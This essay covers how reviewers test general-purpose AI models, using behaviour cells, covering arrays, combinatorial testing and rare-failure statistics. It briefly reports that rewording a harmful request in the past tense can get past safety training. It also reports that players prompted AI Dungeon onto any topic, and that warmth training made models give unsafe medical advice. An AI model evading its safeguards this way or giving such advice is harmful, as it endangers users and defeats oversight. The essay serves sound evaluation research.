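# Generality of AI models and the growing range of behaviour that reviewers must check

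## What a general model is and what reviewing it involves

A general-purpose AI model is a single trained system that performs many kinds of task, including tasks its developer never listed in advance. One model can draft a letter, correct computer code, explain a tax form and describe a picture. Somebody has to check how the model behaves before its developer releases it, and again when a newer model replaces it. This checking, called *review*, includes tests that people run and score themselves, and tests that software runs but whose results people still have to judge. Researchers disagree about how much review a model needs, and above all about whether the amount grows with the range of things the model can do.

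An email spam filter is easy to review because it has almost no range of behaviour. It takes in emails and gives each one of two labels. A reviewer collects a few thousand recent emails, asks people to label them, and calculates how often the filter disagrees with those labels. The resulting error rate becomes outdated when spammers change their habits, but at the time of the review it is most of what a buyer needs. Some narrow systems are harder to review. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* says that organisations predicting criminal risk or child maltreatment mostly still use decades-old statistical methods. It gives safety as a major reason, because testers struggle to foresee every condition in which a more complex model will be used.

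A general-purpose model has no single error rate at all. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries, define general-purpose AI by its ability to perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. Variety alone makes a weak definition, since a model that attempts everything and botches most of it isn't general in any useful sense. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, therefore build performance in. They write the generality of a model M as

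G(M) = E[f(M, t)], with t drawn from Q

where f(M, t) is the model's score on task t, between 0 and 1, Q gives the probability that each task comes up, and E stands for the average. They then concede that an average hides too much: of two models with the same average, one may fail only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. So they also look at how success falls off as tasks get harder. Generality, on this view, is breadth of tasks performed reliably, and a reviewer has to find out where the reliability stops. Somebody also has to choose Q, and a hospital would choose a very different one from a games company.

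### Cells and coverage

Suppose a clinic in Mombasa offers patients a general-purpose model through a phone app. A patient photographs a rash and asks about it in Swahili. The model answers in Swahili and can book an appointment. This use combines a subject domain (medicine), a language (Swahili), a modality, or form of input (a photograph), and a tool (the booking system). Each such combination is a *cell*. A model's *behaviour surface* is all the cells in which it can act, together with its behaviour in each. *Coverage* is the share of cells that a set of tests includes. It can also be the share of smaller combinations, such as all pairs of a language and a tool.

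Now suppose the reviewers have run four batches of tests. They typed medical questions in English, chatted about football in Swahili, asked in English for descriptions of photographs of street scenes, and had the model book restaurant tables in English. The model did well every time. These tests covered medicine, Swahili, photographs and bookings separately, but none covered the cell that the patient is using. The clinic is relying on *transfer*, which means that behaviour learned or measured in one cell holds in another where nobody trained or tested it.

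Transfer might well hold here, but it might also fail in ways that none of the four batches could reveal. The model could recognise the rash but use the Swahili word for a different condition. Or it could tell the patient to see a doctor today and then book the first free slot, which is in three weeks. The advice and the booking are each acceptable on their own, and the fault appears only when the model does both. A fault that occurs only when two or more conditions are present together is an *interaction failure*.

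### The cost argument and the case against it

People who expect breadth to make review expensive reason as follows:

1. A general-purpose model acts in a great many cells.
2. Evidence from one cell does not settle how the model behaves in another.
3. Each cell therefore needs its own tests, and judges who can tell a good answer from a bad one.
4. So the cost of review rises with breadth.

Hardly anyone disputes that the number of cells multiplies with each new language or tool. The need for separate judges is also easy to see in the clinic, where the judge has to read Swahili and know skin disease, and would be no help with tax advice in Korean. But the disputed premise is premise 2, and separate tests and judges are necessary only if it is true.

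The opposing argument has premises of its own:

1. One set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produces the model's behaviour in every cell.
2. Abilities and dispositions are therefore largely shared. A model that reads photographs well does so whatever language the question comes in, and a habit of sending urgent cases to a doctor shows up wherever urgent cases do.
3. Results from a well-chosen sample of cells therefore support conclusions about cells outside the sample.
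4. So the cost of review depends on how many distinct abilities and dispositions there are, and one more language or tool adds little.

People examine each other this way. A medical board grants a licence without watching the candidate treat every disease in every kind of patient. If evidence never carried over, testing would be useless even inside a cell, because each new patient's photograph differs from the ones already tested. Everyone who tests anything therefore assumes some transfer, and the disagreement is about how far it extends and whether reviewers can tell in advance where it will fail.

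Dhar and colleagues accept the sampling but reject the explanation that usually comes with it, which posits a hidden trait I(M), often labelled "intelligence", that determines the score on each task through a function specific to that task. They consider this trait an unnecessary assumption. In their illustration, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo, and the one who looks for a single "athletic intelligence" finds that the three sports place incompatible demands on the design. They instead use a theorem from multitask learning, which states that with n tasks in place of one, the bound on the gap between measured and true error shrinks by a factor of about √n. They read this as a stronger guarantee about unseen but related tasks.

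That guarantee is less useful to the clinic than it sounds, because it covers only average error over tasks from one distribution. A model can have a low average error and still behave terribly in a rare kind of case. The guarantee also doesn't establish whether Swahili skin photographs count as "related" to what the reviewers sampled.

### Where the arguments come from

Both positions predate the current generation of models. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticised benchmarks that are presented as measures of general ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers share to compare models. The paper's title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is said to contain everything in the world. He walks through rooms such as "The Carrot Room", opens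 a door marked "Everything Else", and finds himself outdoors. They argue that these benchmarks, like the museum, are finite, specific, and assembled from what was at hand.

They support this with two cases. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that many researchers treated as a measure of visual recognition in general. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. GLUE, a test of language understanding, began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues. Its makers narrowed these down partly on practical grounds such as licensing, and every task in it was in English. According to TIME, the field considered GLUE solved a year after its 2018 release, and models matched human performance on its harder successor within two years.

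Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated context, rather than larger general benchmarks, and other methods, such as audits and adversarial testing, for broader questions. This is good advice for a narrow product. For a general-purpose model, it leads almost directly to the cost argument, because every context then needs its own test. However, their criticism applies to convenience samples presented as general, and does not show that a carefully chosen sample would fail.

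A few months later, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic published evidence for both camps in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. General performance improves smoothly as developers add computing power, data and model size, and larger models typically improve on a wide range of tasks, as one would expect if abilities are shared. But particular abilities can arrive abruptly. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time; at 13 billion the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. The paper compares this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any given day. A reviewer of the clinic's app needs to know about particular abilities, which are harder to predict than general performance.

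They also stressed that people can type anything into such a model, so some behaviour stays unknown until somebody asks for it. Their example is AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that with the right inputs they could get the model to discuss any topic. A developer who sells a general model for one purpose has not necessarily limited its behaviour to that purpose, so the clinic should assume that its skin-rash app can also be prompted to give legal advice.

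*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, known as HELM (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), was a serious early attempt to map the whole range. Published at the end of 2022, it laid out the space of possible uses before choosing what to test. It defined a scenario as a task, a domain and a language, with the domain specified by what the text is about, who produced it and when. ImageNet gives each model one score, and GLUE gives one score per task. HELM gives a table of 16 core scenarios against 7 kinds of measurement, including accuracy, fairness and toxicity, with 98 of the 112 cells filled. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of those core scenarios, and HELM raised that to 96.0% for 30 models.

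Liang and colleagues could not test every combination of task, domain and language, so they covered each of the three separately. They acknowledged that this could miss important interactions, such as how well a model detects toxicity in text by members of marginalised groups. They also listed clinical, financial and educational data as missing. All the scenarios were English text. The Mombasa clinic would have found almost nothing it could use; the closest match was probably a set of multiple-choice anatomy questions. An outside assessment, *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), says HELM is far ahead of standard practice but is not a robust evaluation of the models' capabilities or risks. It objects, among other things, that HELM uses a single dataset of film reviews to represent all of sentiment analysis.

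The full HELM evaluation of 30 models took 4,939 runs and about 17.4 million queries. The team paid commercial providers $38,001 in fees and used some 19,500 hours of processor time on the open models, which is cheap for that many models. Engineering time and datasets were scarcer, and for large parts of the space of possible tests, few or no datasets existed. If cost does rise with breadth, the increase probably comes much more from the people who write test items and judge answers than from the computing.

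HELM found mixed evidence on whether results carry over. Accuracy, fairness and robustness to disturbances such as typing errors were strongly correlated across scenarios, which favours the sampling argument. But there were serious exceptions. One very large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA answered 72.6% of questions about books and film scripts correctly, the third-best result, but only 38.9% when the testers made small changes to the text.

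### The evaluation gap and jagged abilities

Models have changed enormously since 2022, but the complaint about testing remains. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in use. They trace it partly to bad tests, such as multiple-choice questions that a model can answer by shortcuts, or questions that were already in its training data. Better test design could fix much of that. Another cause is that the possible uses are so diverse that nobody can design tests to anticipate every way of failing. For example, merely putting a harmful request in the past tense sometimes gets round a model's safety training.

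In one experiment they report, researchers gave language models extra training to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Supporters of the cost argument can rightly say that the benchmark results failed to transfer to the conversations that mattered. But a single change of tone worsened behaviour in several unrelated subjects at once, which looks a lot like a shared disposition. A reviewer who knew to look for it might have caught it with a small sample.

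The same report calls current abilities "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at a hard task and fail at one that seems easier to a person. Leading systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. The report's evidence dates from before December 2025, so individual scores have probably changed since. Because of this jaggedness, reviewers can't safely assume, as they might with a person, that a system that can do a hard task can be trusted with an easier one. They can still draw some inferences. For example, models tend to be weaker in low-resource languages, those with little text in the training data, and reviewers who know this can plan for it. Experiments are needed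 to find out how regular such patterns are across domains, languages, images and tools.

Whether the review of one model carries over to the next matters more as the gap between generations shrinks. Suppose a team needs three months to review a model's behaviour and has to start from scratch with each new model. If a new model arrives once a year, the job takes a quarter of the team's time; if one arrives every three months, it takes all of it, and the team can check a new language or tool only by dropping something it used to check. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems already improve markedly from month to month, that researchers increasingly use general-purpose AI to speed up AI research, and that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. They are uncertain whether AI-assisted development will make progress accelerate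 dramatically. But it can shorten the interval between generations without increasing the number of qualified judges, such as dermatologists who speak Swahili.

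## How the number of combinations to check grows

A hypothetical model works in 12 subject domains, 3 modalities and 20 languages, and can call 15 tools. Reviewers face 50 checks if they test each item separately, and about 23.6 million if they test every combination of one domain, one modality, one language and any subset of the tools, including none.

### Items, cells and sets of tools

The smallest plan is to check each item alone, with one test of medicine, one of Swahili, one of the booking tool and so on. That takes 12 + 3 + 20 + 15 = 50 checks. The total grows additively, so a 21st language adds one check. The plan is sound if transfer is perfect.

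If results for one combination of domain, modality, language and tool don't carry over to others, reviewers have to check every combination. With 12 domains, 3 modalities, 20 languages and 15 tools used one at a time, there are 12 × 3 × 20 × 15 = 10,800 combinations. Reviewers would have to check a 21st language with every domain, modality and tool, so it would add 12 × 3 × 15 = 540 combinations, or 1,080 if the model had 30 tools. Each addition to one category therefore increases the number of checks needed for later additions to the other categories.

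A model can also have several tools switched on at once. An assistant that plans a trip might use a search engine, a calendar, a map and a payment service in one conversation. If any set of the 15 tools may be active, there are 2^15 = 32,768 possible sets, including the empty one, and 12 × 3 × 20 × 2^15 = 23,592,960 combinations. A 21st language would add 1,179,648 combinations, and a 16th tool would double the total.

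At five minutes per check, the 50 single items take about four hours. The 10,800 cells take 900 hours, or roughly half a working year, and the 23.6 million combinations take more than a thousand working years. The gap widens as the model becomes more general. If all four lists double in length, there are 100 single items, 172,800 cells and about 6 trillion combinations.

Perfect transfer and no transfer are both hard to believe, and software testers worked out a compromise long before language models existed.

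### Covering arrays

Testers compromise by assuming that a failure needs only a few conditions at once, and by packing as many small combinations as possible into each test case. They call the things that vary *factors* (such as language) and the options for each factor its *values* (such as Swahili or Korean). A *covering array* is a set of test cases in which, for any t factors, every combination of their values appears at least once. Testers call this t-way coverage, or pairwise testing when t = 2.

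The clinic in Mombasa, cut down to two values per factor, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Four cases cover every pair:

| Case | Language | Input | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | typed | none |
| 2 | English | photograph | booking |
| 3 | Swahili | typed | booking |
| 4 | Swahili | photograph | none |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. Four cases are enough because each one covers three pairs. If the model fails whenever a photograph and a booking occur together, case 2 exposes the fault. But no row contains a patient who writes in Swahili, sends a photograph and wants a booking, so the four cases miss a fault that needs all three conditions. To catch it, the reviewers need three-way coverage, which here means all eight combinations. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) point out in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles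 with Machine Learning Components* that a covering array becomes the exhaustive list once t equals the number of factors. They used covering arrays to supplement other methods, because a fault may involve more than t factors.

For the larger model with one tool at a time, pairwise coverage needs at least 300 cases, because languages and tools alone form 20 × 15 = 300 pairs and each case can contain only one of them. The four lists contain 861 pairs of values in total and each case covers six, so about 144 cases would be enough if no pair had to be repeated. Reviewers can reach the minimum of 300 by using each language with each tool once and rotating the domains and modalities so that every remaining pair appears in at least one case. Covering every triple takes at least 12 × 20 × 15 = 3,600 cases, because the largest group of triples combines domain, language and tool. A similar rotation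 of the modalities achieves that number, which is a third of the full grid.

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum number of test cases needed to cover every combination of values for any t parameters as the product of the t largest value counts. Its example has three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. Two of the 36 possible combinations can't occur, which leaves 34, and 9 test cases cover every valid pair of values.

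Suppose the developer now either adds a 21st language or starts letting children use the model, which introduces a fifth factor with two values, adult or child.

| What the reviewers cover | Cases now | Added by a 21st language | Added by the adult/child factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each item alone | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| Every pair | 300 | 15 | 0 |
| Every triple | 3,600 | 180 | 0 |
| Every cell, one tool at a time | 10,800 | 540 | 10,800 |
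| Every cell, any set of tools | 23,592,960 | 1,179,648 | 23,592,960 |

The new factor doubles the full grid but adds no cases to the covering arrays. The reviewers keep their 300 cases and make the user a child in some and an adult in others, so that every language, tool, domain and modality is tested with both. The new language does require extra cases, because language is already one of the two largest factors and each case can use only one language. Adding a factor therefore takes little or no extra testing, while adding a value to a large factor takes more, though still much less than under the full grid.

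With enough new factors the array does have to grow, but slowly. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, use the example of a cockpit full of on/off buttons. Ten buttons have 1,024 settings, yet six tests cover every pair. To see why so few are enough, write down each button's settings across the six tests as a string of ons and offs. If two buttons had the same string they would never differ, and the combination "first on, second off" would be missing. So every button needs a string of its own, and the supply of usable strings roughly doubles with each extra test. The exact rule is that N tests can cover every pair among k buttons as long as

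k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the brackets mean rounding up. Seven tests are enough for 15 buttons, eight for 35 and ten for 126. Triples cost more, but not dramatically: LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows an array that covers every triple of ten on/off factors in 13 tests.

If each of the 15 tools is a separate factor that is either on or off, pairwise coverage reduces the 23.6 million combinations to 240 cases. It needs at least 240 because the two largest factors, language and domain, have 20 × 12 = 240 pairs of values. That many is also enough, because a reviewer who rotated the modalities and tossed a coin for each tool in each case would have a more than 80% chance of covering every pair.

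Ordinary software has factors with more than two values. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, work through a device with 20 inputs of 10 values each, which has 10^20 settings. Covering every combination of four inputs separately would take 48,450,000 tests. But each test contains 4,845 combinations of four inputs, so perfect packing would need only 10^4 = 10,000 tests, and they estimate about 20,000 in practice. With k factors of v values each, the size of the array grows roughly as

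v^t × log k

for a fixed t. Going from 20 factors to 40 raises the logarithm by less than a quarter. Going from 10 values to 20 multiplies the other term by 16 when t is 4.

Covering arrays reduce the number of test cases, but they do less to reduce the need for qualified judges. The 300 pairwise cases still contain all 240 pairings of a language with a domain, and each pairing needs a qualified judge, even if it comes up only once or twice. A 21st language adds 12 more pairings. If such judges are the scarce resource, covering arrays save much less than the raw counts suggest.

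In real systems, some combinations can't occur, for example because a tool works only on photographs. This leaves less to cover, but Serra and colleagues note that finding the smallest array goes from easy to computationally hard as soon as some pairs of on/off settings are forbidden. Testers mostly settle for arrays that are close to the smallest.

### Few conditions per failure in ordinary software

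All of this depends on failures needing few conditions. Mathematics doesn't guarantee that, so the evidence has to come from actual failures. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large data management system that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was building. For each report, they counted the conditions that had to hold together to trigger the failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. They then compared their results with earlier studies of other kinds of software. Most failures needed a single condition, nearly all needed fewer than four or five, and none needed more than six.

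The earlier studies had different results. In 15 years of recalls of medical devices in the United States, tests of all pairs could have detected 97% of the flaws that the records described well enough to classify. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a device that failed when its altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. For the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions explained more than 70% of failures. The results were least encouraging for the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, where tests of all pairs found over 80% of two classes of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interface.

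Kuhn's employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the pattern the *interaction rule*. NIST's *Our Research Program* says that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved at most six variables. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors. It says that in several studies this found every fault that exhaustive testing found, but that it does not guarantee finding all defects.

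Evidence of this kind over-represents simple failures. A failure that needs nine conditions together will rarely happen, and the person who reports it will struggle to say what caused it. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and those were presumably the easier ones to describe. However, the rarity of complicated failures also makes them matter less to most users. Kuhn and colleagues also looked for signs that products already in use fail in more complicated ways than products in development, as many engineers expect, but found none.

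The rule makes sense given how people write programs. A programmer writes a line such as "if the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2, do this", and the mistake is in that branch. Few programmers write conditions with nine parts. A neural network has no hand-written branches, and almost every part of the input can have some influence on its answer. The best explanation of the rule therefore doesn't apply to neural networks, and new evidence is needed to show whether the rule does.

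### Evidence from learned models

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) found that a learned model made more errors on inputs containing pairs of conditions absent from its training data. They trained a network to read upright handwritten digits, then tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors, such as which digit it showed and how dense the ink was, and checked whether each pair of values had occurred in the training images. At a rotation of 30 degrees, the network read 76% of the images correctly when all their pairs had occurred in training, and 51% when at least one pair was new. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%. Unfamiliar combinations of familiar features apparently predict errors well, at least for a small network on an easy task.

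*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) tested whether checking pairs is enough or whether larger combinations bring surprises of their own. It used five classification models, four for images and one for pairs of written questions, and disturbed the inputs in several ways at once, for example by making an image darker, noisier and more compressed. With three kinds of disturbance, each at one of six levels including zero, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 settings. One of them has no disturbance, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. The method tests the models at the settings with up to two disturbances and predicts the results for the other 125.

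If disturbances act independently, reviewers can predict a model's accuracy under several at once by multiplying its accuracies under each one. A model that is right 90% of the time under one disturbance, 80% under a second and 70% under a third should be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three. Tests with two disturbances show whether the disturbances do act independently. Often they don't, so Arif and colleagues train a second, much simpler model on the one- and two-disturbance results to learn how the disturbances interact.

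More than 90% of the predicted accuracies fell within 10 percentage points of the true ones, though this figure includes the settings that the simpler model had learned from. In the hardest region, where all three disturbances were at level 3 or above and every setting was new to the simpler model, the largest error in average accuracy was about 11 points. Across the three- and four-disturbance experiments, the error in overall accuracy stayed below 7%, and the method avoided 60–80% of the model runs. Training on settings with few disturbances also worked better than training on the same number of settings picked at random. These results support the sampling argument, since the simple combinations contained most of the information about the complicated ones. Arif and colleagues say the method may misjudge a model whose larger interactions don't show up in the smaller ones, and suggest running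 some three-way tests when this seems likely.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, looked at individual requests instead of averages and got a less reassuring result. They gave 1,500 questions about photographs to four models that accept both images and text. They damaged each photograph in five ways: blur, noise, compression, changed brightness and changed contrast. They also damaged the wording of each question in five ways: typing errors, slips onto neighbouring keys, character mix-ups like those a text scanner makes, stray spaces and punctuation, and random capitals. Each kind of damage came in four strengths, so every question had 20 versions with only the image damaged, 20 with only the text damaged, and 20 × 20 = 400 with both. Including answers to the undamaged originals, the four models gave about 2.6 million responses in total.

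Because Wan and Wang ran the whole library, they could replay any smaller test suite and count what it would have missed. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, answered 540 of the questions correctly both in the original and in all 40 versions with a single kind of damage. It got 155 of these (28.7%) wrong in at least one of the 400 versions that combined kinds of damage. For the newer Qwen3-VL, the figure was 170 of 658 (25.8%). In one case, a slight blur and a light scrambling of characters each left the answer correct, but together they changed it from "Black" to "Brown".

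Only about 0.5% of the joint answers were wrong, so the usual way of reporting such results would have hidden the problem. But each question has 400 joint versions, so even a tiny failure rate can affect many questions. Qwen2.5-VL's 1,111 joint errors fell on 29% of the 540 questions. If they had been spread at random, about 87% of the questions would have had at least one. This suggests that some questions are fragile in a way that no test with a single kind of damage reveals.

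Adding harsher tests reduced the share of failures that reviewers would miss, but did not eliminate them. If reviewers added the 25 combinations that pair each image damage with each text damage, both at full strength, and accepted only the questions that passed, 14% of the accepted questions would still fail elsewhere in the library for Qwen2.5-VL, and 11% for Qwen3-VL. With 100 combinations that paired image and text damage at equal strength, the figures were 8% and 7%. The question about the colour black passed all 25 of the harshest combinations but failed on milder ones.

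Wan and Wang then compared covering arrays with other ways to choose 25 joint tests per question. They used four factors, which were the kind and strength of image damage and the kind and strength of text damage. They built 64 different arrays of 25 cases, each covering every pair of values from any two factors.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Fragile questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Fragile questions found, Qwen3-VL |
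|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average) | 53% | 57% |
| Harshest combinations first | 65% | 68% |
| Where three other models had failed most | 80% | 80% |

Pairwise coverage did clearly better than random choice, but even the best of the 64 arrays did worse than the simple rule of trying the worst combinations first. An array spreads its cases evenly, whereas the failures were concentrated in certain places, and reviewers who had some idea where to look did better by checking there.

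These failures do not necessarily break the interaction rule, because each can be seen as needing just two conditions, a damaged photograph and a damaged question. But if image damage is a single factor with 20 values and text damage is another, covering every pair takes all 400 cases and saves nothing. The array of 25 is small only because it treats the kind of damage and its strength as separate factors, and it therefore doesn't cover every pairing of a particular image damage with a particular text damage. The question itself is also a condition, with 1,500 values here and no limit in real use. So in learned models the number of conditions per failure may well stay low while the number of values per condition, which most increases the size of a covering array, becomes enormous.

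The failures look real. When Wan and Wang reran the two Qwen models' joint failures, about 90% recurred, while fewer than 1% of matched successes turned into failures. They also checked by hand 71 failures from questions that counted as fragile because of a single wrong answer, and upheld 57. A bigger doubt is whether the results apply to larger models. The four tested have between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems, and Wan and Wang accept that larger models might give different fractions. The tests also used blur and typing errors rather than languages and tools. For both reasons, 29% is not an estimate of how often a leading model fails when a known language is combined with a known tool.

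The two 2026 studies are compatible. Arif and colleagues predict average accuracy to within several percentage points, and the joint failures that Wan and Wang count make up only about half a percentage point of all joint answers, so the prediction error would hide them. Testing small combinations can therefore tell a reviewer a lot about whether a model's accuracy will collapse when many conditions are combined, but it can't guarantee that a particular request will keep working. Nor does a guarantee for one model automatically apply to a newer one. Qwen2.5-VL answered 385 questions correctly in every version, but Qwen3-VL, which is more accurate overall, did so for only 307 of them.

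### Unlisted factors, vague values and single tests

A covering array covers only the factors that somebody thought to list. In their experiment with rotated digits, Cody and colleagues used four factors, one of which came from a second network that sorted the images into regions by general appearance. When they left that factor out, the relation between coverage and errors disappeared, because the other three barely changed as the digits rotated. A reviewer of a language model can easily omit an important factor without knowing it. For example, few people would have listed grammatical tense before learning that rewording a harmful request in the past tense could get a model to answer it.

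Some researchers measure coverage, meaning how many of a network's internal states the tests activate, instead of listing combinations to check. It is unclear whether this helps. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers in this area, describes the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

The values are also a problem, because human language has no short list of them. Testers of ordinary software have a milder version of this problem with continuous quantities such as temperature. They divide the range into classes and assume that if the program handles one value in a class correctly, it handles the rest. Kuhn and colleagues consider this reasonable when the classes are well chosen. It often is reasonable for temperature, but it is a very strong assumption for a class such as "a medical question in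 Swahili", which includes rashes and drug doses, formal Swahili and Nairobi slang, and patients who switch to English halfway through a sentence.

Reviewers can make the classes finer, but this raises the counts even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose they split medicine into 30 specialities. The invented model now has 41 domains instead of 12. Pairwise coverage rises from 300 cases to at least 41 × 20 = 820, and three-way coverage from 3,600 to at least 41 × 20 × 15 = 12,300, which is more than the entire grid had before. Any figure for the size of a behaviour surface, including the 300 and the 23.6 million, depends on how finely somebody chose to divide it.

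When a model takes several steps, their order also matters. Kuhn and colleagues warn that covering arrays may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. An agent that calls one tool after another, perhaps from a growing set, is software of this kind.

Finally, an array guarantees only one test of each combination, which is often not enough for a learned model. A conventional program that fails on a pair of settings usually fails every time, but a learned model may fail on some photographs and not others, or give different answers to the same input. Cody and colleagues caution that testing each combination once may therefore be inadequate. If the clinic's model misnames the condition in one Swahili photograph out of ten, a single test will pass nine times out of ten. Reviewers who want a failure rate have to repeat each case with fresh examples, which multiplies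 every count above. At 100 repeats, the 300 pairwise cases become 30,000 answers to judge, nearly three times the number of cells in the full grid.

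## How many tests each part of the range needs

The number of repeats that each case needs depends on how rare a failure the reviewers want to rule out. Suppose a model fails at a rate p on some kind of request, and the reviewers try a random sample of n such requests. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a clean run unlikely, so the reviewers can work out how high p would have to be for a clean run to happen only 5% of the time:

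(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and the approximation works well for n above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to their fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. After 60 operations without complications, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above about 5%. For 13,000 results without a failure, *The First Positive*, an article about false positives in medical tests, gives the exact limit as 2.9954/13,000.

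To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 requests, reviewers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so reviewers would need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. If the developer fixes the fault, reviewers have to start the count again, because the earlier trials tested a different version of the model.

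The reviewers also have to notice the failures, and they often have a second model grade the answers. If that model misses half of the bad answers, the limit doubles to 6/n. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) says that most AI evaluations either report no uncertainty or treat such a model's raw grades as correct.

### Fifty parts and one average

Suppose the reviewers divide the behaviour surface into 50 parts, such as 50 languages, and want the 1-in-1,000 limit for each part. They need 50 × 3,000 = 150,000 trials. At five minutes per answer, 3,000 trials take 250 hours and 150,000 take 12,500 hours, or about seven working years. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, note in *HiBayES* that the computing for a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. Even at $100 a task,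 150,000 tasks cost $15 million.

Even 150,000 trials don't quite show that every part is below the limit, because each of the 50 statements has its own 5% chance of error. For 95% confidence in all 50 together, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.9, and the total rises to 345,000 trials.

If the reviewers can run only 3,000 trials, each of the 50 parts gets 60, and seeing no failures limits each part's failure rate only to 3/60, or 5%. But if every part receives an equal share of the traffic, the same 3,000 trials limit the model's average failure rate to 1 in 1,000. Combining the 50 separate limits would give an average of 5%, which is 50 times too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when people combine several rule-of-three limits.

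A low overall failure rate can hide a high failure rate in one part of the range. Suppose a model handles requests in 50 languages. One language receives 2% of the traffic, and the model fails 5% of requests in it but none in the other 49. The overall failure rate is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests in every language has the same average. But at a million requests a day, the first model fails 1,000 of the 20,000 requests in that one language.

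Reviewers who ran 3,000 trials on this model in proportion to traffic would expect about three failures. That is only 0.1% of all trials, but sorting the results by language would show three failures in the bad language's 60 trials. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends sorting results this way. It also recommends mapping all the categories before testing and choosing "a suitable number" of cases for each, but gives no figure. The rule of three shows why sorting alone isn't enough. If the bad language failed 1% of the time instead of 5%, 60 trials would find no failures 55% of the time. A language with 0.1% of the traffic would get only three trials.

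Some evaluations can be stopped before all their trials have run. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a rule for doing this and compares the conclusions from shortened runs with those from the full 2,000 trials. Stopping early is sensible when a model is clearly good or clearly bad at something. It doesn't help much with rare failures, because 500 trials without a failure only support an upper limit of 3/500 on the failure rate.

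### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. A single safe answer is therefore little evidence of how likely the model was to fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that a given request produces a given behaviour, which they call the *elicitation probability*. They used the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger batch of requests.

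Suppose, as an invented example, that the riskiest request in a typical 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the riskiest in a typical 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent halves from 8 to 4 when the number of requests grows tenfold. If it keeps halving, the riskiest request in 10,000 has a probability of 10^−2, and the riskiest in 100,000 has 10^−1. A test with 1,000 requests would probably not have produced the behaviour, but the forecast would still have shown the developer the risk at larger numbers of requests.

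More exactly, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, suggests that for many distributions the share S of requests scoring above ψ follows

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

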